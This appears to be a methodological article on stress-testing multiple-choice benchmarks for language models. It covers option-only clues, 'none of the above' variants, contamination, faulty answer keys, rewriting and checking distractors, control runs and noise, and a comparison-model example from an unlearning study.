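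A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with a contrast set, in which paired questions share their options but have different correct answers. One question asks what some aerosols block when they lower temperatures, and another asks what increases moisture. Both offer "the sun" and "rain". A model that ignores the questions will pick the same option both times and get exactly one of the two right.

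They built the set from six commonsense benchmarks without writing any new text. A program searched 7,611 items for pairs in which each item's correct answer closely matched one of the other's wrong options, which gave 820 questions. Three doctoral students compared a sample of 50 with randomly paired options and found the matched wrong options more plausible.

Twelve models, from families such as LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma, ranked in nearly the same order on the contrast set as on the original items. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. This means that about four of the 66 pairs of models changed order with five examples, and about three with ten.

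This is good evidence that option-only clues didn't determine which of those models scored highest. The clues could still have affected the scores, since adding ten points to every model's score would leave the ranking unchanged. The contrast items also have only two options, which leaves fewer patterns to exploit than a list of four or more.

Later work has mostly found that the options affect scores considerably. Cho et al. (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, report that standard scoring methods are vulnerable to superficial features of the options in several formats, including lettered prompts. When Cao and colleagues removed items that models could answer without seeing the question, MMLU scores fell by 12 to 19 points. The larger models still did best on the remaining items, which agrees with Balepur and Rudinger's finding about rankings.

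### Elimination and the least wrong option

A model that doesn't know the answer could rule out each wrong option as false, or it could just rank the options and choose the one that seems least wrong. Both strategies work as long as the correct answer is among the options. If it isn't, a model that rules out false options should reject them all, while a model that only ranks them will still choose one.

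In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, then asked the model whether each option was true or false on its own. On MMLU, GPT-4o accepted 27% of the wrong options as true and Llama 3 70B accepted 58%. A general tendency to say yes could also explain this, and Llama 3 70B did accept 97% of the correct options. Either way, choosing the correct option from a list doesn't show that the model would reject the others if asked about each one separately.

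In another test, "None of the above" replaced the correct option and so became the right answer. GPT-4o chose it 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B only 23%, although each had answered all of the original questions correctly. These results are more consistent with the models ranking the options against each other than with them rejecting each wrong option.

Wang and colleagues also took questions that the models had got wrong and replaced the chosen distractor with meaningless symbols. The models then answered between 31% and 58% of them correctly. Random guessing among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time, so the bottom of that range is not evidence of hidden knowledge. But on MMLU, all seven models scored above 33%, with results from 40% to 58%. In many of those cases, the model probably knew something that favoured the key, but one attractive distractor outweighed it.

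"None of the above" is also the basis of a general method for making benchmarks harder. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) automatically replaces one randomly chosen option in each item with this phrase. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.1 points across 18 open models, with individual drops of 7 to 20 points.

That average combines two changes. In a four-option item, the program removes the key a quarter of the time, and "None of the above" becomes the right answer. The rest of the time, it removes a distractor and the original key stays correct. Elhady and colleagues don't report the two cases separately.

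*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of replacing a distractor with "none of the above" to the effect of replacing the key. The study tested 28 models on MMLU and asked them to reason before answering. Scores stayed close to normal when the phrase replaced a distractor and fell by 30% to 50% when it replaced the key. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7% when the key was missing. In a related experiment, a version of Llama 3 8B scored 63.2% on standard items, 64.1% with a distractor replaced and 28.5% with the key replaced. If the option to replace were chosen at random, the average score would drop by 8 points, all of it from the items that lost their key.

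Missing keys can't explain every drop in WiCkeD, though. The program left about 20% of MMLU unchanged, because in those items the key is only the best of several acceptable answers, and without it the next best would be right. In the rest, it replaced one of the four options at random, so it removed the key from about 20% of all items. Qwen2.5-7B fell nearly 26 points, from 74.0% to 48.3%. Going from all right to all wrong on the items without a key would account for only about 20 points, so the model also lost points on items that kept their key. The solved examples in the prompt also contained "None of the above", which may have led the model to choose it too often.

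A model may score low on items without a key for reasons other than weak knowledge. Students also find these items harder. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "None of the above" was correct. Some items may also have been faulty. The researchers used GPT-4o to decide which questions could take the phrase, and people agreed with its judgement on 72% of a sample of 200. A model may also be biased against choosing the phrase. Extra training on such items raised Llama 3 8B's score from 28.5% to 57.7% when the key was missing, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when a distractor was missing instead. Apparently, the training largely taught the model to choose the phrase more often.

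How well a model rejects a whole list of wrong options depends on how relevant they are to the question. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested recent decision models, which assign probabilities to listed choices, on lists where the only correct entry was "none of the above". The models chose that entry in 93% to 100% of lists when the other options were taken at random from other questions. When the lists used the question's own wrong options, the models chose it in 79% to 88% of lists on HotpotQA, a general question-answering set, and in only 7% to 37% on ECtHR, a legal one.

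Current language models still score much higher when they can see the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2,576 medical questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. If the models had known the answers to 50.9% of the questions, guessing blindly among four options on the rest would have raised their accuracy to about 63%. The remaining 19 points may come partly from eliminating wrong options, using clues in the options, recognising answers the models couldn't produce, and having options to clarify questions that are otherwise too vague.

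### Memory of familiar option sets

A model may also have seen the item before and could connect its set of options with a particular answer. Changing a wrong option would then make the set less familiar, even if the new option were no harder to reject.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 175 questions from NEJM, a benchmark of medical cases. Clinicians agreed that nobody could answer these questions without the accompanying image. Each question has five options, so random guessing scores 20%. The researchers replaced one to four distractors with options from other questions in the benchmark, and ran every version with and without the image. In another version, they replaced one distractor with "Unknown".

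| Model and input | Original | One "Unknown" | One replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced | Four replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no image | 37.7% | 42.9% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5, image | 66.3% | 71.7% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | 37.1% | 45.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% | 26.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | 67.4% | 69.7% | 72.0% | 73.7% | 82.3% | 92.6% |
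| o3, no image | 37.7% | 34.3% | 29.7% | 27.4% | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| o3, image | 61.7% | 67.4% | 68.6% | 70.9% | 80.6% | 89.1% |

The same new distractors raised some scores and lowered others. When the models had the image, accuracy rose because most of the new options didn't fit the picture and the models could rule them out. Gu and colleagues call the replacements irrelevant in one place and plausible in another, but these gains suggest that most were easy to reject.

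Without the image, a question may contain little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so the test is close to an option-only test. GPT-5 scored well above chance with the original options and exactly at chance once all four distractors were new. If it had merely remembered the key, or preferred common diagnoses, it should still have picked the key from the new list more often than chance, so it seems to have needed the original distractors. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign of learned associations between questions and options, and note that many of the items are publicly available online. But the original distractors were presumably chosen to resemble the key, and random replacements remove that resemblance too. The fall to chance therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5 relied on memory or guessed from the resemblance among the options, as in the "air pressure" example.

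A simpler explanation for the gain from "Unknown" is that a model that never picks that word has four options left instead of five, which would raise a blind guesser's score from 20% to 25%. GPT-5's gain without the image was also about five points, or nine questions. However, o3 lost three points without the image, although the researchers write that all models benefited. With 175 questions, differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

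Cao and colleagues made a similar comparison on ordinary text benchmarks. When models saw the options without the questions, shuffling the options barely changed average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, which went from 38.4% to 38.2%. Replacing the distractors with wrong options from other items made a much larger difference, lowering Qwen2-72B's option-only accuracy on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%. That is still above chance, so the model seems to favor some correct answers whatever distractors appear with them. The researchers suspected that the rest of the effect came from contamination.

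To test this, researchers trained models on benchmark items, then measured how often the models chose the right answer from the options alone. This accuracy rose with the number of benchmark items in the training data, with correlations above 0.9 on three benchmarks. The researchers also trained a model on the test items of 15 subjects and compared its results on those subjects with its results on 15 others from the same benchmark.

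| Model and benchmark | Trained subjects, before | Trained subjects, after | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, MMLU | 30.8% | 63.1% | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, CMMLU (a Chinese counterpart) | 33.3% | 62.9% | 32.0% | 34.4% |

Training on the items themselves can produce high option-only accuracy. The model also gained nine points on MMLU subjects it hadn't trained on, which memory of those items can't explain. It probably learned something general about how correct options differ from wrong ones.

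Cao and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of option-only accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show how much of Qwen2-72B's 48.8% came from copies of the test items in web text. It shows the effect of several training passes over the items, which is much more exposure than a few copies among trillions of words.

Estimates of how many items leaked vary widely. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large web collection used for training and classed 27.7% of MMLU and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge as contaminated. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* searched for text matching 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them. When it tested whether models could fill in hidden parts of the same questions, it flagged 72.5% on average. That figure probably includes some questions that a model can complete without a leak.

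Nananukul and Kejriwal tested whether current models had memorized the questions by showing them only the options and asking them to reconstruct the question. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%. The models may have inferred some of these questions rather than remembered them, since four rare drug names greatly narrow down what a question is likely to be about.

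The models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. But questions that a model answered correctly and couldn't reconstruct made up 56% to 71% of the total, depending on the model. This makes it unlikely that memory of whole items accounts for most of these medical scores. It doesn't prove that the questions a model couldn't reconstruct were new to it, because a model may have seen a question in training and still fail to reproduce it.

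### Telling the four influences apart

Any of these influences could cause a drop in accuracy after rewording, but they would produce different results in other tests. In the table, "accuracy" means accuracy when the question is included, and the first test leaves each distractor's length and style unchanged.

| Influence | Distractors reworded, same meaning | One distractor made longer | All distractors replaced by irrelevant ones | Test repeated on newly written items |
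|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No change | Choices move to the longer option | No change from this influence if lengths match | The effect remains |
| Pattern in the set | Accuracy changes only if the pattern does | Accuracy changes only if the pattern does | Option-only accuracy falls | Option-only accuracy stays above chance |
| Elimination | No change | No change | Accuracy rises | The effect remains |
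| Memory of the set | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy may fall | Option-only accuracy falls | The effect disappears |

Length is the easiest feature of wording to isolate. Researchers can lengthen each option of an item in turn and check whether the model chooses the longer one. They also need a version in which all the options are long, because a single long option stands out from the others, and that could affect the choice separately from its length.

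The wrong answers a model picks can show whether it uses elimination. If it ranks the options, removing the correct answer should make it pick its second choice, and that choice should stay the same when the options are reordered. If the model is guessing, or relied on recognizing a list of options that has now changed, we wouldn't expect it to pick the same wrong option each time.

Patterns and memory are the hardest to separate, because replacing the distractors disturbs both. New items can separate the two if the same kind of examiner writes the items in the same way, since a different writer may leave different clues. Cao and colleagues came close to such a test with subjects left out of the training data. In those subjects, option-only accuracy rose by nine points on MMLU and two on CMMLU, compared with about 30 on the items in the training data.

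## Writing new wrong options and checking that they are still wrong

People often call humid air heavy, so someone who rewords "humidity" in the barometer item might choose "heaviness". But a barometer responds to the weight of the air above it, which makes "heaviness" a fair description of pressure. The item then has two right answers, and a model can lose the point by choosing "heaviness" for a correct reason.

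A careful test follows these steps:

1. Check the original item, its key and its wrong options.
2. Fix the stem and the key, so that they are identical in every version.
3. Choose one kind of change, such as same-meaning rewording.
4. Write several variants of each distractor.
5. Check every variant for meaning, falsity, fit with the stem, length and overlap with other options.
6. Have people who know the subject review a random sample, and publish how many variants they rejected.

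### Checking the original key

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Some are copying mistakes, where the source gives B as the answer and MMLU gives C. The reviewers who checked the questions produced a corrected selection called MMLU-Redux.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for more wrong answer keys by comparing models' answers. Their preprint of December 1, 2026 covers 5,406 MMLU items and 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 items, all 12 models chose the same option, and it differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these disputes. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. MMLU-Redux had already dealt with 34 of the errors,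 so 29 were new.

One of the disputed items asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because nobody in the US produced the system.

A stress test would treat the right answer to this item as a distractor. If researchers reworded it more clearly, more models might choose it and lose the point. If they replaced it with a false claim, the item would have no right answer, and a model might choose the key instead and gain a point. Neither change in score would measure knowledge of trade.

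Agreement among models misses many wrong keys. The comparison included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and all 12 models agreed against the original key in only 34 of them, or 40%. If the method finds the same share of errors in items that MMLU-Redux didn't cover, those items contain about 72 wrong keys, of which it found 29. With the 85 corrected keys, the 5,406 items would then contain nearly 160 wrong keys, or about 3%.

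Models can agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement does not prove that a key is wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight candidate answers from language models agreed. Between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79% were wrong on a much harder one. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among 12 models is weaker evidence than agreement among 12 independent experts. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which used questions about pictures, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the answers between items reduced this to about 26%. An expert should therefore check an item when many models reject its key, but the models' agreement alone is not enough reason to change the key.

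Even a correct key may not be the only defensible answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 of their medical questions. Claude chose its own answer before rating the key and didn't see the tested models' answers. Of the 445 audited questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 60 were still flagged after a second review. Only six of these had a wrong or outdated key, while the other 54 were ambiguous or had another equally defensible answer. Removing all 125 flagged questions from the benchmark raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. Clinicians have not yet confirmed the flags.

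Auditors often save money by checking only questions that some model got wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks, notes that this misses faults in questions that every model answers correctly. Those faults matter in a stress test because a distractor may be arguably correct but so badly phrased that no model chooses it until somebody rewords it.

### Changing one thing at a time

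The barometer item passes the first check because a barometer measures pressure, and a meteorologist would reject speed, humidity and temperature. From here on, the stem and the key keep their exact wording, and in a lettered prompt the key also keeps its letter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose among legal options without seeing the question, it was right 12% of the time when the key came first and 65% when the same key came last. Someone who rewords the distractors and also shuffles the options could easily mistake the effect of the order for an effect of the wording.

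Suppose the researchers choose same-meaning rewording and start with the wrong option "humidity". They need several variants because a single one may have an oddity that nobody notices, and the measured effect would then be specific to that phrase. They should also decide in advance how to use the variants that pass, for example by drawing one at random. Keeping the variant to which a model assigns the highest probability would by itself lower accuracy, as calculated earlier.

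A checker can put each candidate into a full sentence, such as "A barometer measures the dampness of air", and judge whether that sentence is true without knowing which option it came from.

| Candidate for "humidity" | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| dampness | Keep | Same claim, one word, same length |
| moisture | Keep | Same claim, one word, same length |
| heaviness | Reject | Describes pressure, so it is correct |
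| mugginess | Reject | Implies warmth too, so it overlaps with "temperature" |
| evaporation | Reject | Names a process, and the stem asks for a property |
| the quantity of water vapour present in the air | Reject | Far longer than the other options |

To check that a new wording keeps the old meaning, the checker asks whether either statement could be true while the other is false. Muggy air is warm and humid, but humid air can be cold, so changing "humidity" to "mugginess" narrows the claim. An item with that change would be labeled as reworded even though its wrong option had been replaced with a different one.

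Reworded options should be checked for falsity as well as for unchanged meaning, because a change of meaning small enough to miss can make a wrong option right. In one item from a Ukrainian exam for judges, the question is which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option has "various" in place of "minor". Another wrong option gives the child property rights in intellectual property, whereas the civil code grants personal non-property rights. A model that rewrites these options to sound more like real law could easily restore the code's wording and create a second correct answer.

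Fit with the stem matters because a test-taker can reject "evaporation" on grammar without knowing anything about barometers. Length matters too. Zhao and colleagues found that a single longer distractor can lower a model's score by itself.

Wrong options that overlap in meaning can also help a pupil find the answer. If "humidity" and "dampness" were both in the list, a pupil could rule out both, because they mean the same thing and only one option can be right. Published tests contain such errors. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) mentions an item that repeats a wrong option in GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

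### Model-written options in MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and language models wrote many of the added wrong options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checked MMLU-Pro against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions, using language models as judges with a separate prompt for each rule.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
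|---|---|---|
| Items with implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |
| Items with a distractor that is correct | 10% | 22% |
| Average accuracy of ten models | 79% | 63% |

One MMLU-Pro item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key gives "zero", and a model added "does not change" as a wrong option. Both are correct, so models split their choices between them and accuracy falls. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) had earlier found similar faults in MMLU-Pro. On each of seven items, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option, and it did not match the key. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or several options were correct.

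The faulty options explain at most part of the 16-point difference in accuracy, because a longer list of options is harder to guess from and MMLU-Pro also has questions from other sources. The judges' percentages are also rough. On the writing rules, the best single judge agreed with human readers at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 10% for MMLU is also higher than the 6.49% that *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimated for errors of every kind, so the judges probably flag too many items. The increase from MMLU to MMLU-Pro is more reliable than either percentage, since the same judges checked both.

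Correcting an item can introduce new errors, so a corrected item needs all the checks again, including those it passed the first time. This also applies when a model makes the corrections. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and gave them a list of the writing errors in each question. The share of items with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but between 56% and 68% of the rewritten items had an error that the original didn't have. In a revision of HellaSwag, the share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, while the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%.

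### True legal statements as wrong answers

A distractor can be a true statement about something else, because it only has to be wrong as an answer to its question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tried such distractors on the Ukrainian judges' exam, which has 11,990 four-option items with official answers. The exam's writers often make a wrong option by misstating the law, and models can spot the misstatement without seeing the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the official answer 38.3% of the time from the options alone.

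Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in 197 questions with the correct answers to other questions. Each replacement came from the same branch of law and matched the original in type and length. All four options then stated real law, so a model could no longer find the correct answer just by looking for a true statement.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 197 items | Original distractors | Borrowed true statements |
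|---|---|---|
| Options only | 38.6% | 16.8% |
| Question and options | 79.2% | 74.6% |

With the new options, the model can no longer guess the answer, but its score of 16.8% is below the chance level of 25%, so the options contain a clue that points away from the key. Ovcharov had chosen statements similar to the question, which also made the three distractors similar to one another and different from the key. When he chose statements similar to the key instead, the clue pointed towards the key, and no rule that he tried brought the score to 25%.

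Such a clue distorts the ordinary score. A model that knows half the answers and otherwise picks whatever looks right would score about 69% with the original distractors and about 58% with the borrowed ones, a loss of 11 points with no change in its knowledge of law. The 58% is also below the 62.5% it would get by guessing blindly on the half it doesn't know.

Ovcharov goes further and calls the new set as exploitable as the old one, because an adversary could invert the model's choices. But simply avoiding the model's choice and picking one of the other three options at random would gain little. It would be right about 28% of the time, compared with 38.6% for following the model on the original set. Looking for the odd one out might work better, but he doesn't report a score for it.

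With the question present, accuracy fell by only 4.6 points, or about nine items, which could be chance. Borrowed statements could also cause a real drop if some of them correctly answer their new questions. A person under 14 has several legal rights, so a true statement about a different right would be a second correct answer to the item above. This is more likely when the distractors come from the same branch of law, so each one needs to be checked against its new question.

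Another possible repair is to discard items that a model can answer without the question. Ovcharov showed Haiku the options of each item eight times in random orders and removed the items that it got right at least five times. Haiku's option-only accuracy on the remaining 8,128 items was 20.4%, again below chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used to select the items, scored 51.5% on them. The filter removed items with clues that Haiku could use, but left items with clues that only a stronger model could use.

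GPT-5.6 might have memorized the exam, which has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov tested two other recent models for memorization by hiding a wrong option and asking for its exact words. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of the hidden options almost word for word and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%, so both had probably been trained on some of the items. But when the question was hidden, they did no better on the items whose wrong options they had reproduced than on the others. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain most of their success, though this doesn't rule it out for GPT-5.6.

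A stress test should therefore measure option-only accuracy before and after the change, using several models, including the strongest one under test. It should also correct for any tendency to pick one letter. Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time on the filtered items, and A was correct in 29% of them. That tendency could explain its score of 29.2%, which might otherwise be taken as a small sign of clues in the options.

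The problem doesn't arise in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions whose options only refer to numbered statements in the stem, such as "i and iii". Without the stem, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%. These options reveal almost nothing by themselves, but they also contain no wording to change. Researchers would have to change the statements in the stem instead, which would make it a different test.

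### Choosing who writes the options

Ovcharov also had Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors, and a second model confirmed that each was wrong. Without seeing the question, Sonnet chose the correct answer in 38.1% of the 113 items with the new distractors, compared with 27.4% of the human-written versions. The difference is about 12 items, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Ovcharov doesn't treat the effect as established. He also reports no other model's score on the new distractors, so Sonnet may have recognised its own style, or the distractors may have been easy for anyone to dismiss.

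The lower scores on MMLU-Pro suggest the opposite, that model-written distractors lead to more errors than human-written ones, although the longer option lists and faulty options could also explain much of the drop. Both effects could occur together, because a distractor's style may give it away when the question is hidden and the distractor may still tempt a model that sees the question but doesn't know the answer.

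Having a model from another company write the wrong options helps only partly, because a claim that seems plausible to that model will probably seem plausible to many of the tested models too. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, cite research that found that models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, even across model families. That research wasn't about wrong options, but it fits with the finding that models often share the same wrong answer.

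Zotos and colleagues measured how common each option's concept is in Wikipedia, using questions from two university courses and a public science set. Among human-written options, correct answers tend to be more common than wrong ones, and always choosing the most common option beat random guessing by up to 9%. Wrong options written by language models often showed a similar pattern. Checkers should therefore look for lists in which only the correct answer is a familiar term, even when people wrote the options.

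Some benchmarks test the same model that wrote their wrong options. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL-32B to write wrong options for questions about videos of young children. That model averaged 66.4% on the public part of the benchmark, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B averaged 73.9%. So Qwen3-VL-32B had no obvious advantage, but without human-written options for comparison, nobody can tell whether writing the wrong options raised or lowered its score.

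It is reasonable to use a language model for same-meaning rewording, because the claim already exists and a reader can compare the two versions side by side. The model should come from a family that isn't being tested. Using two models from different families and reporting their results separately is better, because Janeiro and colleagues found that the effect of a rewording can depend heavily on which model wrote it.

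A subject expert needs to write the new wrong options, and may use a model for ideas. The expert also has to check that each option is wrong, because a model that shares the tested models' misconceptions is poorly suited to judging this. Balepur and colleagues' audit offers some support for having experts write with help from models. Among the benchmarks that didn't come from student exams, SuperGPQA, which was written this way, had the fewest writing flaws.

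### Having people review a sample

Reviewers should know the subject. Balepur and colleagues avoided online crowdworkers because earlier research had found that crowdworkers disagreed with experts about question quality 25% of the time. Reviewers also shouldn't know which options are new. Researchers can add some deliberately faulty options, such as "heaviness", to estimate how many faults the reviewers miss.

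The number of new options reviewed determines how small a drop in accuracy researchers can interpret. If reviewers find no faults in 60 randomly chosen options, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 options without a fault. If 1% of new options are accidentally correct and each item has three of them, about 3% of items have a second right answer. That could lower the score of a model with perfect knowledge by up to three points, so a drop of that size would tell researchers little about what a model knows.

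Reviewers can find faults faster by starting with suspicious items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* used unusual patterns in models' answers to choose items for expert review, and up to 84% of those items were faulty. But items chosen this way can't be used to estimate the fault rate of the whole test. Reviewing only the items a model failed can also bias the test, because each faulty item removed is one the model got wrong, so its score can only rise.

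The audit in *Jais 3* is a useful model for publishing the results. It removed 935 of 15,675 items (6%) from a test covering several Arabic dialects. The problem was in the answer key for 48% of the removed items, in the options for 28% and in the question for 24%. A stress test can likewise report how many wordings each check rejected, and list them, so that readers can judge how strict the checks were. For "humidity", the entry would list six variants and four rejections: one was a correct answer, one overlapped with another option, one didn't fit the stem and one was too long.

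## Running the comparison: controls, changed answers and statistics

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 items with their original wrong options and 76% with rewritten ones that passed every check. The drop could still come from chance, sensitivity to any change in the prompt, or the style of the new text. Researchers can test these explanations by running the model on other versions of the same items and giving the test to a second model.

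| Extra run | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The original test again | Random variation between runs |
| The original options in a new order | A general sensitivity to any change in the list |
| Only the key reworded | New text that is simply more or less natural than the old |
| All options reworded | A contrast in style between the new distractors and the old key |
| Both versions on a comparison model | New items that are harder for any model |

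A model that writes out its answer usually picks each token partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on two runs. Running the original test again shows how often this happens. Option-text scoring and letter probabilities involve no random choice, so a second run should give almost the same result. A large difference points to a fault in the software.

For prompts that label the options with letters, it is important to include a control run that only reorders the options. If the model's score drops as much in this run as it does when the wrong options are reworded, there is little reason to attribute the drop to the new wording. Researchers can skip this run with option-text scoring, because the program scores each option separately.

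The run with only the key reworded is most useful for option-text scoring. If the new wordings are smoother than the examiners' prose, rewording the distractors will lower accuracy and rewording the key will raise it. Changes in opposite directions therefore suggest that the score depends on how natural the text is. Researchers must draw each new wording at random for this comparison, because picking the most probable one would produce the same pattern by itself.

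When only the wrong options are reworded, the correct answer is the only option left in the examiner's style, and a model may pick or avoid it for that reason. Rewording every option removes this difference in style.

### How many answers change by chance

Suppose a model always gets 700 of the 1,000 items right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. Its expected accuracy is 80%. Between two runs of the identical test, about 100 items will switch between right and wrong, roughly 50 in each direction, and accuracy will usually move by about a point or less. A four-point drop would be very unlikely to come from this variation alone.

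Changes unrelated to the question also alter some answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The words were strings of random letters, so nothing in them could help or mislead. Each model answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts.

For each question, they calculated how much the share of right answers changed (Δ) and combined the changes in two ways:

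- change in accuracy = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) ÷ N
- instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) ÷ N

Gains and losses cancel out in the first formula but add up in the second. The researchers also calculated the average loss for the 10% of questions with the largest losses.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model is right, so instability would be above zero even if the extra text had no effect. To estimate this noise, the researchers drew both the "before" and the "after" answers from the runs without extra text. They subtracted the resulting values from the instability and worst-tenth figures. On MMLU-Pro, the results were:

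| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 points | 2.4 points | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 points | 4.6 points | 26.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 points | 4.3 points | 19.7 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 points | 8.3 points | 47.3 points |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, because gains on other questions offset a loss of about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

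The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Answers to ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. Answers did tend to change more on questions that a model already got right only some of the time, but the link was modest. So if a model's answer to a single question changes after someone rewords a distractor, that alone is weak evidence of a problem with the distractor.

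These models used no reasoning or the lowest setting available. When Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. A stress test should therefore use the same reasoning setting in every run and report it.

The experiment did not change the answer options, so researchers can't subtract its figures from the result of a distractor test. But even ten tokens of made-up words caused measurable instability, and rewording three short options changes about as much text. Researchers could add a similar amount of meaningless text to the original prompt and count how many answers change. Only changed answers beyond that number, when the options are reworded, would be evidence of an effect specific to the options.

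### Using a comparison model

A 2024 experiment on unlearning shows how testing a second model helps when new options might make a test harder for every model. Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers usually check the result by asking questions about dangerous topics, which the model should now fail, and harmless questions, which it should still get right.

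In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed the harmless questions, which came from MMLU, by replacing one randomly chosen wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. This term appears often in the text used for unlearning training but is unrelated to most of the questions. The team tested Zephyr-7B, an open model, before and after unlearning with a common method called RMU.

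| Harmless questions | Drop for the original model | Drop for the unlearned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 2 points | 20 points | 18 points |
| All MMLU questions | 12 points | 27 points | 15 points |

The original model's drop is an estimate of how much the new option lowers scores without unlearning. Subtracting it leaves the extra loss associated with unlearning, which is 18 points in college biology and 15 overall. Someone who tested only the unlearned model might have attributed all 27 points to unlearning.

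The subtraction assumes that, without unlearning, the swap would have lowered both models' scores by the same amount. This is reasonable here because one model is a retrained copy of the other and the two scored similarly on the unchanged questions. The comparison would be weaker with two unrelated models. The unlearned model's score also ended up close to chance, where it had little room to fall further, so 15 points may understate the effect.

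The virus's name seems to have disrupted the model's use of biology knowledge it still had. The model had done much better on the same questions, with the same correct answers, when the virus wasn't in the list. The drop therefore doesn't show that unlearning erased that knowledge.

The original model's 12-point drop is harder to explain, because an irrelevant option should be easy to reject. Thaker and colleagues attribute it to the general brittleness of language models on multiple-choice questions. Repeating the test with an equally strange but harmless term, such as a river's name, would show whether the unlearned model reacts to the virus in particular or to any out-of-place option.

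They also tested a version with extra training meant to make unlearning more robust. With the virus in the list, it scored below chance in every category, so it may have chosen the virus more often than chance. Counting how often it chose each wrong option would show whether it did.

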